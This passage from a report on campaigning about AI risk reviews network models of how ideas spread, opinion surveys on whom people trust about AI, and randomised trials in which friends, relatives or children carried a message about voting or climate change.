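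The model covers only personal influence, and Watts and Dodds explicitly excluded media figures and bloggers, so it does not apply to an online creator with a million followers. However, *Influential Networks* (Centola, 2019) describes a similar limit for news stories on social media, where accounts with over 100,000 followers strongly influenced their direct followers but the stories rarely travelled much further. The simulations also began with a single person, whereas a campaign can recruit hundreds. Even a modest advantage may be worth having if influential people are cheap to find, and Watts and Dodds accepted that this depends on costs. They also described their models as neither realistic nor exhaustive.

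News coverage weakens the case for seeking out well-connected people. According to *Network hubs cease to be influential* (Rossman and Fisher, 2021), an idea spreads faster from a central person than from a random one if people can learn of it only through the network, but even a little advertising removes this advantage. People who see an advertisement don't have to wait to hear the idea from friends. AI risk has had heavy news coverage in 2026, so by this reasoning a campaign gains little speed by starting with the best-connected person in town. That person could still be more convincing in conversation, which this kind of model does not address.

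### When one contact is not enough

Whom to recruit also depends on how many sources a listener needs to hear from. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that acquaintances, or weak ties, are especially good at spreading information. Close friends influence each other more, but they tend to know the same people and hear the same news. An acquaintance is more likely to belong to a different circle and to carry news, such as word of a job, between the two circles.

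In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) argued that this holds for simple contagions, such as colds and football scores, which can spread through contact with one source. Complex contagions require contact with at least two different sources. If a simple contagion has a 10% chance of passing at each exposure, ten exposures to the same friend give a 65% chance (1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰). If the contagion is complex, ten exposures to that friend have no effect without exposure to a second source.

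Centola and Macy suggested several reasons why people might need more than one source. A surprising claim is more credible when different people make it, and joining a movement seems more legitimate once several friends have joined. Some collective actions are worthwhile only if enough others take part. All three reasons could apply to AI risk, particularly to a request to join a protest.

The best network for spreading an idea depends on how many sources people need before they adopt it. In a ring where each person knows the two nearest people on either side, one new friendship across the ring creates a shortcut for a simple contagion, which needs only one source. If everyone needs two sources, the shortcut takes three friendships between the same two neighbourhoods, and if everyone needs three, it takes six. Replacing local friendships with random ones is unlikely to create these wider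 shortcuts and likely to break up the clusters through which the idea was already spreading.

A campaign should scatter its messengers widely if its message spreads as a simple contagion, but recruit several people in the same congregation or workplace if it spreads as a complex one. Spreading concern about AI risk may involve both, since people can hear of a warning from one source but may need several to accept it. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review of network research, describes a model in which a belief system that conflicts with a person's settled beliefs spreads as a complex contagion. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) cites research in which political hashtags needed reinforcement from several sources, while more ordinary content often spread after one exposure.

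Complex contagion makes persuasion bias more worrying. In these models, a person adopts an idea once enough friends have adopted it, regardless of where those friends got it. Three members of a congregation who watched the same video may be enough to convince a fourth, though she has learned only what was in the video. Close groups provide the most reinforcement, but their members are also the most likely to share sources.

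Later work has narrowed the case for concentrating on close groups. In Centola and Macy's basic model, adoption is impossible below the threshold and certain above it. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reported that some randomness in adoption is enough to make ties between distant groups helpful again. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, went further by varying both the chance of adopting at each exposure before a person has met enough different adopters for reinforcement to begin (p₁) and the higher chance afterwards (p₂).

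If adopters influence others for only one round, an idea can spread through a random network when p₁ exceeds 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of contacts each person has. With ten contacts, that is about 11%. Above this level, each adopter convinces at least one more person on average without any reinforcement, and random ties reach new people sooner. Clustered networks reached at least 5% more of the population than random ones in at most 22% of the combinations of p₁ and p₂. They did so only when p₂ was at least 1.9 times p₁, and Wan and colleagues note that studies of real peer influence rarely find a ratio above two.

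In most of these simulations, then, scattering messengers would work at least as well as concentrating them. But the simulations treat all ties as equally strong and ignore homophily. They compare ways of arranging ties, so they don't test whether a sister is more persuasive than an acquaintance.

### Reach against strength

Suppose a broadcast reaches 100,000 people and changes the minds of 0.5% of them, or 500 people. If conversations change the minds of 4% of listeners, they are eight times as effective per person, but volunteers would have to talk to 12,500 people to match the broadcast. If each volunteer talks to five friends, that takes 2,500 volunteers. Both percentages are invented, and getting real ones would require trials of conversations between friends.

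Some listeners will pass the message on. *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, by Watts and Jonah Peretti (Harvard Business Review, 2007), gives a formula for the total audience. If a message first reaches N people, and each person it reaches passes it to R new people on average, the total is about N ÷ (1 − R), as long as R is below 1. With an R of 0.5, a starting audience of 10,000 grows to 20,000.

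Whether onward conversations favour personal messengers depends on who passes the message on. The table extends the invented example, assuming that each onward conversation also changes the minds of 4% of its listeners.

| Who passes the message on | Minds changed by the broadcast and the talk it starts | First-round listeners a conversation campaign needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 500 | 12,500 |
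| Only people who changed their minds, each telling three new people | 568 | 12,500 |
| One in ten of all those reached, each telling one new person | 944 | 21,250 |

In the second case, each person persuaded goes on to persuade another 0.12 people on average (three listeners at 4%). Both campaigns grow by the same proportion, so the number of conversations needed to match the broadcast stays at 12,500. In the third, people pass the message on whether or not it convinced them. The broadcast then starts about 11,100 conversations, which change another 444 minds, and matching it takes 70% more conversations than before. The broadcast gains more because many viewers who were not persuaded may still mention it to a friend.

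Conversation campaigns would compare better with the broadcast if their listeners passed the message on much more often than viewers do. If R were 0.5 for their listeners and 0.1 for people who saw or heard about the broadcast, the campaigns would need only about 11,800 first-round listeners to match the broadcast's 944 changed minds. But friends of friends often know each other, so many later conversations in a close group would reach people who had already heard the message. Hoeken and Strick's review suggests that the message may also become shorter and less accurate as it is passed on.

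Long chains are rare online. Sharad Goel described research in *The Myth About Viral Marketing* (MIT Sloan Management Review) in which fewer than 4% of cascades went more than one person beyond the initial adopter. Spoken conversations may behave differently, but a campaign would be unwise to count on them spreading far by themselves. Watts and Peretti recommended first reaching a large audience through ordinary advertising and making the message easy to share, so that even a low R would add many people. In the invented example, persuading one viewer in ten to raise the subject with a friend nearly doubles what the broadcast achieves, and most of that gain comes from those first conversations.

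## Surveys of whom people trust about AI

Since 2025, several pollsters have asked people whom they trust about AI. The rankings depend heavily on what the trust is for. Friends and relatives ranked first in most countries surveyed when the question was who tells the truth about AI, while university researchers ranked first in a survey about guidance on AI safety.

### Who tells the truth about generative AI

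The strongest result for personal messengers comes from *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), by the public relations firm Edelman. In October 2025, Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries. Respondents rated on a nine-point scale how far they trusted various kinds of people to tell them the truth about generative AI, the type that produces text and images. Edelman counted a score of 6 or more as trust. The table covers nine of the thirteen kinds of people rated.

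| Share who trust each to tell the truth about generative AI | Brazil | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and family | 69% | 88% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| Someone like me | 78% | 87% | 62% | 68% | 68% |
| Scientists or AI researchers | 72% | 87% | 55% | 60% | 53% |
| My CEO (employees only) | 67% | 83% | 46% | 52% | 50% |
| My coworkers | 59% | 85% | 48% | 51% | 47% |
| Scientists at companies that help develop AI | 65% | 87% | 47% | 47% | 43% |
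| Technology journalists | 55% | 84% | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| CEOs in general | 54% | 83% | 33% | 32% | 27% |
| Online creators who cover technology | 40% | 84% | 22% | 25% | 27% |

In the United States, trust in friends and family was 18 points higher than trust in scientists and 44 points higher than trust in CEOs. Friends and family also led scientists in Britain and Germany, but by less. In Brazil, scientists were ahead by three points, a gap small enough to be chance. In China, every group scored between 80% and 88%, so the ranking there means little.

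Trust in friends was almost the same in Brazil, Britain and the United States, between 69% and 71%, but trust in scientists was 72% in Brazil and only 53% in the United States. The large gap between friends and scientists in the United States is therefore mainly due to Americans trusting scientists less than Brazilians do.

Edelman's heading for its results advises speaking through peers, "the only consistently trusted voices" on generative AI. That description depends on the firm's cutoff for trust. Elsewhere in the report, it treats 60% or more as trust and 50–59% as neutral. By that standard, friends in Germany just qualify as trusted at 60%, while scientists there fall short at 55%. In each of the five countries, more than half of respondents trusted scientists.

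Respondents trusted colleagues much less than friends. In every country colleagues scored below scientists, and in the United States they scored slightly below the respondent's own CEO. This undercuts the advice Fortune (2025) drew from the poll, that employers should promote AI through peer-to-peer communication instead of messages from the top. Fortune based that advice on the score for "someone like me", but the peers an employer can recruit are coworkers. A campaign that asks people to talk to their coworkers about AI risk could have the same problem. People choose their friends, and they may take "someone like me" to mean someone who already agrees with them.

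The other scores fit the idea that listeners judge a source on honesty as well as expertise. Scientists at companies developing AI presumably know at least as much about it as other researchers, yet Americans trusted them ten points less. Familiarity also seems to increase trust. Half of American employees trusted their own CEO on AI, while only 27% of all Americans trusted CEOs in general, though the two figures come from different groups.

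Campaigners can learn little about local figures from the poll, because its list had no doctors, pastors or teachers. It also covered online creators as a class, and someone who distrusts creators in general may still believe the one she watches every evening, much as employees trusted their own CEO more than CEOs in general.

Edelman also didn't ask about catastrophe, so a respondent may have been thinking about whether ChatGPT gives good recipes or whether it will take her job. The report is about how to make people more enthusiastic about AI, and its closing advice is that people need to discover the benefits through experience and among peers. If friends are good messengers, they can help AI companies too, since a brother who finds a chatbot useful every day may do more to calm his family than any company statement.

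### Guidance on AI safety

Researchers ranked first in a survey much closer to the subject of AI risk, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to steer technology away from extreme large-scale risks, published the report. The survey covered 2,000 American adults and ended less than two weeks before Edelman's began. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed the best people at almost all mental work. About two thirds considered the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

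Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports on a survey that asked people whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. Respondents favoured AI researchers at universities, with international bodies also near the top, and 69% chose AI researchers or international bodies. Researchers at non-profit organisations and independent technology journalists also did well, while AI companies and their leaders scored much lower.

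One in five respondents trusted nobody. That answer was most common among people who had never used AI (35%), but 30% of those very concerned about AI's long-term impact also gave it. Worried people are thus harder than average to reach through experts and institutions, and friends may be able to reach them instead. Neither Bryson Gillette's written findings nor the institute's summary mentions friends or relatives, so the survey can't show whether respondents would have trusted them more than the researchers, or whether people who trusted nobody would have trusted their own families.

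Trust varied with knowledge of AI. The pollsters tested respondents on 16 things that AI can or cannot yet do. Of those who scored highest, 26% trusted nobody. The lowest scorers, about 15% of the sample, trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers. People who know least about AI may therefore be less inclined to favor an expert's warning over a company's reassurance.

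Respondents mainly learned about AI from social media, the traditional news media and science communicators. Americans may most want to hear about AI safety from university researchers, but few follow researchers' work directly. Much of what researchers say reaches the public through somebody else, so a friend who passes on a researcher's warning could be trusted partly because of the researcher's authority.

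### Trusted to do what?

Laughlin's report for Morning Consult used a third question, about whom Americans trust to use AI responsibly. Its net scores are the share who trust a person or organisation to do so minus the share who don't. People rated themselves highest, at +16, followed by family members at +7 and friends at +5. AI companies scored −14. The list did not include scientists.

Friends still ranked high, but only slightly more Americans trusted their friends to use AI responsibly than distrusted them. Health care providers came close behind, with a net score of −1. In Edelman's poll, though, 71% of Americans trusted friends and family to tell the truth. Perhaps people trust their friends to be honest about AI but not to use it carefully.

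The wording also seems to change the order of groups lower in the rankings. Morning Consult's respondents placed AI companies ahead of news organisations, which scored −22. Edelman's American respondents placed technology journalists ahead of CEOs, 40% to 27%. The categories don't match exactly, but the difference makes sense. A newspaper that publishes many machine-written articles may be using AI badly, while its technology reporter still describes AI more candidly than a chief executive would.

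The contrast is even larger for government agencies. Only 25% of Americans in Edelman's poll trusted regulators to tell the truth about generative AI. But when Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, national regulatory agencies came second, just behind international scientific organisations. Voters can want an agency to have power over AI companies without believing everything the agency says.

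Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) describes a survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on whom Americans trusted to build AI. University researchers came first with 50%, followed by the US military with 49%.

| Source | What respondents judged | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman, US figures | Who tells the truth about generative AI | Friends and family | Someone like me |
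| Bryson Gillette | Whom to trust for guidance on AI safety | University AI researchers | International bodies |
| Bryson Gillette | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI | International scientific organisations | National regulatory agencies |
| Laughlin | Who can use AI responsibly | Yourself | Family members |
| Campus Technology | Whom to trust to build AI | University researchers | US military |

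Pollsters also offered different lists of answers, and some left out friends or left out scientists, so the wording of the questions can't explain every difference in the results. Of the five questions, the one about safety guidance is the most relevant to a campaign on AI risk, and it gives the least support to the idea that friends are the best messengers.

### Company leaders

The leaders of AI companies do badly in most of these polls. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in them. Johnson (2026) wrote in an opinion article, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, that most voters don't trust these leaders to make decisions in society's interest. Only 12% of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that the leaders of American AI companies were generally credible and trustworthy, but that item was one of sixteen positive statements, and the most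 popular drew only 31%.

Ratings of individual leaders are also low, but unfamiliarity may explain part of this. In a poll of young people covered by TechSpot, 31% trusted Sam Altman of OpenAI, who came second among the technology executives listed, and 24% trusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei's lower score does not necessarily mean that more people distrust him, since 73% of American adults had no opinion of his company, according to Laughlin. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked 15th out of 100 in an annual reputation survey of the most visible brands.

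Opinions of AI companies also vary with politics and income. OpenAI's reputation score in the same survey was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026. In Morning Consult's poll, AI companies' net score for using AI responsibly was +11 among people in households with incomes of $100,000 or more and −22 among those in households below $50,000. A chief executive's warning or reassurance would therefore reach people who already hold very different opinions of AI companies.

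### Scientists and party politics

Politics may keep some people from listening to scientists. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Nearly equal shares of Democrats (49%) and Republicans (47%) rated AI in the two highest categories of risk to society. But the report notes that the parties differ over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind.

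A campaign with scientists as its spokespeople might therefore create a party divide on a subject that has mostly not had one. Friends and relatives would be less likely to do so, since they often share the listener's politics. This is an inference from two separate findings, and the survey did not test how people react to a scientist's warning.

Eom and colleagues also scored respondents on what they call the cultural authority of science, which combines trust in science as a way of producing knowledge, acceptance of scientists as participants in public decisions, and confidence that science benefits society. Among high scorers, 75% supported AI research, compared with 50% of low scorers. The groups differed much less on risk, with 48% of high scorers and 53% of low scorers placing AI in the two highest risk categories.

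Respect for science is correlated with support for AI research but hardly at all with fear of AI. One reason may be that the public hears both from scientists who build AI and from scientists who warn about it. A high trust rating for "AI researchers" does not show which of these scientists people would believe.

### Chatbots as a rival source

People can now also ask an AI system whether AI is dangerous, and many say they trust what it tells them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* found that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The index draws on seven rounds of questions put to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries.

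The headline probably overstates the result. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* reports what appear to be the underlying figures. In it, 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The share who trusted a chatbot but not officials could therefore be anywhere from 30% (if everyone who trusted officials also trusted chatbots) to 58% (if nobody trusted both). Only asking each respondent to compare the two directly would show how many trust chatbots more.

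The project also found that 55% of participants trusted chatbots, while about 34% trusted the companies that make them. Part of the gap may come from how the questions were worded. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, participants judged whether chatbots would act in their best interests and whether companies would "do what is right". The finding is still plausible, since a person can value a chatbot while distrusting the company that makes it.

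People trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than they trusted chatbots. The share who trusted faith and community leaders was about 12 points lower than the share who trusted chatbots. This seems to favour doctors over clergy as local messengers for a campaign, but the question was about acting in people's interests. Doctors earn trust through their work on health, which gives patients no reason to think that their doctor understands AI. CIDRAP's *New global health misinformation survey reveals deep divides* reports that 80% of respondents trusted their own doctor for health information and 73% trusted medical scientists and other experts.

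Americans appear to trust chatbots less than the project's global sample does. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* found that 34% of American adults had high or very high confidence in AI tools in December 2025. A friend's warning would therefore have less competition from chatbots in the United States than in the global sample.

### What climate surveys add

Researchers have studied trust in messengers on climate change for much longer than on AI. In both cases, experts warn of a danger that most people can't assess for themselves. But climate scientists broadly agree that human activity is changing the climate, while AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

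A 2026 study by MacInnes and colleagues used answers from 6,479 people in 13 countries, who rated how far they would trust each of 14 sources to tell the truth about climate change and what to do about it. According to Altiorem's *Who do we trust on climate change, and why?*, the data came from a 2023 Edelman survey. Edelman also designed the AI questionnaire and used the same nine-point scale in both, so the study does not independently support the result on AI.

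The researchers divided most of the sample into 5,771 people who believed in climate change and 509 sceptics. Believers trusted scientists most. Sceptics rated friends, family and "someone like me" above scientists, according to The Society Pages, and placed no other source above the midpoint of the scale. Glessmer (2026) points out in *Currently reading MacInnes et al. (2026)* that scientists still came third of the 14 sources among sceptics.

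Sceptics trusted friends most because they trusted scientists less than believers did, while the two groups rated friends almost the same. Whether someone was a believer or a sceptic accounted for 11.5% of the variation in trust in climate experts, but no more than 0.3% of the variation in trust in friends and similar people. In Edelman's figures on AI, trust in friends is also steady across Brazil, Britain and the United States, while trust in scientists varies.

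MacInnes and colleagues concluded that campaigns should equip friends and relatives to talk about climate change, particularly with sceptics, but their data can't show that this would work. A sceptic's friends are often sceptics too, and she may trust them on climate change because they agree with her. The sample of sceptics was also small, averaging about 39 per country.

The study's results on style may be more useful to campaigners. Believers and sceptics both most often chose supporting data and research as a mark of a trustworthy messenger. Academic credentials mattered to 34% of believers but only 19% of sceptics, and sceptics put relatively more weight on messengers who didn't dismiss opposing views. This suggests that people may trust a friend's warning about AI more if the friend brings evidence and accepts disagreement.

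A survey about climate information found nearly the opposite. *Scientists are 'most trusted' source of climate information in global-south survey* (Tandon, 2025) reports that Richard Carson and colleagues surveyed 8,400 people in Chile, Colombia, India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Respondents trusted scientists most in every country except Vietnam, where they trusted television programmes more. They trusted friends and religious leaders least.

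Differences between the countries may explain part of the contrast, and Edelman's Brazilian result is consistent with this. The respondents were also unusual in having internet access and a median age of 31. Luis Sebastian Contreras Huerta, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, warned that people may claim more trust in scientists than they show in practice, because that seems the proper answer.

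The method could matter just as much. Carson and colleagues made people rank 12 sources against each other, whereas Edelman's respondents rated each one separately. The two approaches can reverse the order even if nobody changes their mind. Take 100 people whose answers match Edelman's American totals, with 71 trusting friends and 53 trusting scientists:

- 53 people give scientists a 9 and friends a 7.
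- 18 people give friends a 7 and scientists a 5.
- 29 people give both a 4.

Edelman's method counts a score of 6 or more as trust, so 71 people trust their friends and 53 trust scientists. If the same people had to rank the two, 53 would put scientists first and 18 would put friends first. These individual scores are invented, but the published totals don't rule them out. Most Americans could therefore trust scientists more than their friends about AI, even though more Americans trust their friends than trust scientists.

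Surveys about scientists in general may also overstate how much people trust those who study a disputed danger. In a survey of nearly 70,000 people in 68 countries, Omid Ghasemi and colleagues found that people overall trusted climate scientists less than other scientists, according to UNSW's *Most people trust climate scientists less than other scientists, but not everywhere*. People could similarly trust researchers who warn about AI less if the subject becomes as politically divisive as climate change.

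### The friend people have in mind

None of these polls specified what the "friends and family" believe about AI, so respondents had to imagine them. Most people probably picture someone who broadly agrees with them. The nearest evidence is Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* (2026), in which 70% of people were unwilling or hesitant to trust someone whose values, facts, ways of solving problems or cultural background differed from their own.

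This matters because a messenger on AI risk tells people something they don't already believe. Suppose a man trusts his friend completely, and the friend tells him that AI could kill everyone. The man may take the warning seriously because it came from his friend, or he may decide that his friend has been misled by online videos. We can't tell which will happen from his earlier trust rating.

People who are wary of those unlike them do not always trust those nearby more. Even the more insular respondents in that survey trusted scientists (74%) more than neighbours (61%). They rated these groups in general rather than on a particular subject, so the American preference for friends over scientists on generative AI may be specific to AI, or to questions about telling the truth.

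A friend can also be honest by admitting that she has no idea whether AI systems could escape human control, so rating her as honest doesn't necessarily mean deferring to her on a technical question. The Collective Intelligence Project found a similar gap between trust and deference in its work on chatbots. Many participants trusted what chatbots told them, but only 3.7% were willing to let an AI system make the choice itself, according to CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media*.

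Edelman came closer to measuring influence when it asked about online creators. Of the 48% who trusted a food or lifestyle influencer, 62% said they would trust, or consider trusting, a company they currently distrust if such an influencer vouched for it. These respondents were predicting their own behaviour. Edelman recommends this "trust brokering" to its readers. DiResta (2026), in *Crisis of Trust 2026*, considers the advice only a little more sophisticated than telling companies to use influencers.

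A more informative poll would ask respondents to choose between people who disagree. It could describe a close friend who fears an AI catastrophe and a university researcher who thinks the fear is unfounded, and ask whose view is more convincing. A randomly chosen half of the sample would see the two views swapped. If people sided with the friend in both versions, personal trust would be outweighing expertise. If they sided with whoever was less alarmed, their answers would depend more on the view expressed than on who held it.

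## Trials in which friends and relatives carried the message

In a trial, researchers can record what people do after a real friend contacts them, rather than asking them to imagine a friend, as surveys do. Most of the large trials concern elections. American public records show who voted, though not for whom, so researchers can measure turnout without relying on self-reports.

### Friends' faces on Facebook

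In the biggest trial, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*) randomly divided adult American Facebook users into three groups on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million saw a notice that urged them to vote, linked to polling places and offered an "I Voted" button. It also showed the profile pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. Another 611,000 saw the notice without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no notice.

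The researchers matched 6.3 million users to voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw a notice with their friends' faces than among people who saw no notice. The notice without faces had an estimated effect of 0.00 points. The impersonal notice and the one with friends differed only in the pictures, so the difference in turnout between them was due to the friends' faces.

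However, Facebook only placed those friends' pictures beside its own message to show users that people they knew had voted. The friends did not speak to anyone. The equivalent for AI risk would be a petition page that shows which of a visitor's friends have signed, rather than a sister explaining why she is worried.

Bond and colleagues also checked whether the notice affected the close friends of the people who saw it. They identified close friends by how often each pair interacted on the site, which gave about ten per user. For each close friend assigned to the version with faces, a user became 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on voting. They estimated that 280,000 extra votes came through close friends and 60,000 from seeing the notice directly.

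That result looks like a two-step flow, but it is less certain than the direct effect. In simulations of the experiment with no influence between friends, 95% of the estimates fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points, so the observed figure was only just outside the range expected by chance. Any error in that figure also grows when it is multiplied by ten friends and millions of users.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. The notice, together with news-feed stories about friends who had voted, raised turnout by 0.24 points. The news-feed stories alone had no clear effect. Each close friend assigned to the notice added about 0.10 points. Every version of the 2012 notice could list friends who had voted, so this trial could not show how much listing them contributed.

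### Texts from friends, and texts that nobody sent

In Schein, Vafa and colleagues' *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (2021), friends sent the message themselves. Users of a phone app called Outvote picked contacts they wanted to remind about the 2018 midterm elections. The app queued these contacts and opened a text message to each in turn, but skipped 5% of them at random. Users had chosen the names before any were skipped, so both groups in the trial consisted of people whom their friends wanted to text. If volunteers had been told to text contacts drawn at random, they would have messaged bosses and ex-boyfriends, and the texts might have felt like spam.

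Many users gave up partway through their queues, so only 29% of the people the app did not skip received a text. Of those it skipped, 13% received one anyway, in some cases because the user put them back in a queue. The trial therefore has two results, the effect of being assigned a messenger and the effect of hearing from one.

Suppose a campaign has a list of 2,000 friends of its volunteers and picks 1,000 at random for the volunteers to talk to about AI risk. The volunteers talk to 300 of them, and also to 50 of the other 1,000. A month later, 540 people in the first group and 520 in the second support a law on AI safety. The effect of assignment is 2 percentage points. Assignment produced 250 extra conversations per 1,000 people, so the effect of contact is

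(54% − 52%) ÷ (30% − 5%) = 8 percentage points.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. A campaign should expect 20 new supporters from another 1,000 names, because its volunteers will again skip most of the list. The 8 points are the effect of a conversation, and only on people who were contacted because of the assignment. Friends whom volunteers don't contact may be harder to persuade. The calculation also assumes that assignment affects people only through the conversation.

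Comparing people who received a text with those who did not does not measure the text's effect, because volunteers choose whom to contact and may have favoured friends who were likely to vote anyway. Among the people assigned to a text in the group that Schein and colleagues analysed most closely, turnout was 79.3% for those who received one and 78.6% for those who did not, a gap of 0.7 points. Among the people the app had skipped, the same comparison gives a gap of 5.6 points.

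That group consisted of 27,464 people who were fairly near the front of a queue and whose voting records the researchers could identify reliably. Of those assigned to a text, 43% received one, compared with 17% of those skipped. After adjustment for age, past voting and other characteristics, being assigned to a text raised turnout by 2.1 percentage points, and receiving one raised it by 8.3. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of receiving a text runs from 1.2 to 15.3 points, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

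No group in the trial received the same text from a stranger. For comparison, the researchers cite a review in which mass texts from organisations raised turnout by an average of 0.44 points, even though such systems often deliver to over 90% of their targets. The friends' texts appear much more effective, but the two figures come from different voters and elections. About 98% of the friends' texts used the app's suggested wording or something close to it, so any advantage probably came from the sender's name and relationship with the reader.

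Schein, Blei and Green found a weaker result in a follow-up using the same app during the 2020 presidential election. They shuffled the order of each queue so that chance decided who came last and probably received no text. Among 81,204 people, they estimated that contact raised turnout by 2.2 percentage points, but they could not rule out zero effect. They suggest that reminders have less effect in a high-profile election because more people would vote anyway. Among people whose contact depended on the assignment, about 67% would have voted without a text in 2018, compared with estimates of 74% to 97% in 2020. A friend's message about AI risk might likewise add little when the subject is already prominent in the news.

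### Supervised captains and forgotten pledges

A small, closely supervised trial produced the largest effect of assignment. Green and McClellan (2020), in *Turnout Nation*, studied 43 volunteer "captains" before local elections in November 2019. Each captain listed about 20 friends, relatives or acquaintances, and the researchers randomly chose half of each list for the captain to encourage to vote. Captains often contacted people several times, by phone or in person. Turnout was 13.2 percentage points higher among the 387 people chosen than among the 386 not chosen.

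In Ohio, an organiser checked on the captains constantly in the last ten days and wrote that "at times it felt like I was badgering them." The effect there was 17.1 points, compared with 9.5 at the other sites, where supervision was looser. The difference could easily be chance, and nobody had assigned the supervision at random. Still, it fits the researchers' view that earlier efforts disappointed because volunteers didn't follow through. Across the whole trial, the effect was 13.2 points, which amounted to only about 51 extra votes, a little more than one per captain.

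A much larger trial with less committed volunteers found no clear effect on turnout. In 2022, canvassers for Vote Rev Action Fund stopped people in public places in four states, and 30,838 of them pledged to remind up to five friends to vote. Once voting began, a random half of those who pledged received text message reminders, and some also received a handwritten letter. According to Vote Rev Action Fund's *High-traffic pledge collection* (2024), turnout among the friends of people who got a reminder was only 0.3 points higher, well within the range of chance. *High-traffic relational pledge collection* (2024), a journal article on the trial, concluded that the reminders were not an effective use of resources. Many of the friends may have heard nothing, so the result doesn't mean that they ignored the message.

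Using people's own contacts isn't always cheap either. An evaluation published by One Fair Wage, a group that campaigns on tipped workers' pay, estimated that a 2018 programme of this kind raised turnout by 1.2 percentage points, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Taken at face value, it meant each extra vote cost about $700.

| Trial | What chance decided | Effect on turnout in percentage points (95% range) | Stranger or media message for comparison |
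|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and colleagues, 2010 | Whether users saw a notice with friends' faces | 0.39 (0.06 to 0.72) | The same notice without faces |
| Jones and colleagues, 2012 | Whether users saw a notice and stories about friends who had voted | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.44) | None without friends |
| Schein and colleagues, 2018 | Whether the app skipped a friend | Assignment 2.1 (0.3 to 3.9); contact 8.3 (1.2 to 15.3) | None |
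| Green and McClellan, 2019 | Which names a captain had to mobilise | Assignment 13.2 (6.9 to 19.5) | None |
| Schein and colleagues, 2020 | A friend's place in the queue | Contact 2.2 (−2.3 to 6.7) | None |
| Vote Rev Action Fund, 2022 | Whether people who had pledged got texts and a letter | Assignment 0.3 (−0.5 to 1.1) | None |

### Why voting is an easier request

A text about voting doesn't have to change anyone's beliefs, because most people who receive one already think voting is good and know how to do it. Schein and colleagues suggest that friends' texts worked because they were personal, came from someone the reader knew, and carried some social pressure, since the reader might not want to let the friend down. None of these explanations requires the friend to know anything about politics.

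A friend who warns that AI could kill everyone is making a technical claim that researchers disagree about. The listener may ask how a computer program could do that, and whether the warning persuades them may then depend on the friend's answer. Social pressure can also make people act without changing their beliefs. A man might sign a petition to please his brother and still think the danger is science fiction.

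The election results therefore apply best to people who already worry about AI but have done nothing about it. For them, a friend's request to write to a legislator or come to a meeting is like a reminder to vote. The request puts less pressure on them, though, because few people think good citizens have a duty to write letters about AI. On the other hand, many adults have a long-standing habit of voting or not voting, while most have probably never been asked by a friend to do anything about AI, so a first request could have more effect.

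### Climate lessons that reached parents

The trial closest to the case of AI risk measured concern about climate change. In *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents*, Lawson, Stevenson and colleagues (2019) recruited middle-school science teachers in coastal North Carolina and randomly chose which of them would teach a course on climate change. The course had four classroom activities and an outdoor project, and each pupil interviewed a parent. Parents rated their concern from −8 to +8 at the start and end of the school year. The final sample had 292 parents from 238 families.

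Concern rose in both groups, but parents whose children took the course gained an average of 4.29 points more. The paper reports a probability of 0.006 that chance alone would produce a difference this large, which would put the 95% range at very roughly 1 to 7 points. Conservative parents gained the most, fathers gained more than mothers, and daughters seemed more persuasive than sons. These comparisons rest on small groups, including only 35 fathers whose children did not take the course, and each only narrowly passed the usual statistical test.

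If the result for conservatives holds up, a relative can raise concern in people who usually resist the message. The children interviewed their parents rather than arguing with them. Lawson told Scientific American that the team had left climate change out of the questions to keep them ideologically neutral, so children asked whether their parents had noticed changes in the weather or the sea level. A similar interview about AI might ask parents what has changed at work, though their answers would more likely concern jobs than human extinction.

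It is less clear that the children caused the whole change. The concern of children who took the course rose by 2.05 points more than that of other children, about half the difference among parents. Lawson and colleagues concluded that the children's growing concern fully explained the effect on parents. Yet in their regression, parents in the course group still gained 1.57 points more after the researchers adjusted for each child's change. Parents may have learned something elsewhere. The paper describes the course as having no direct contact with adults, but according to Scientific American, parents were invited to see the outdoor projects.

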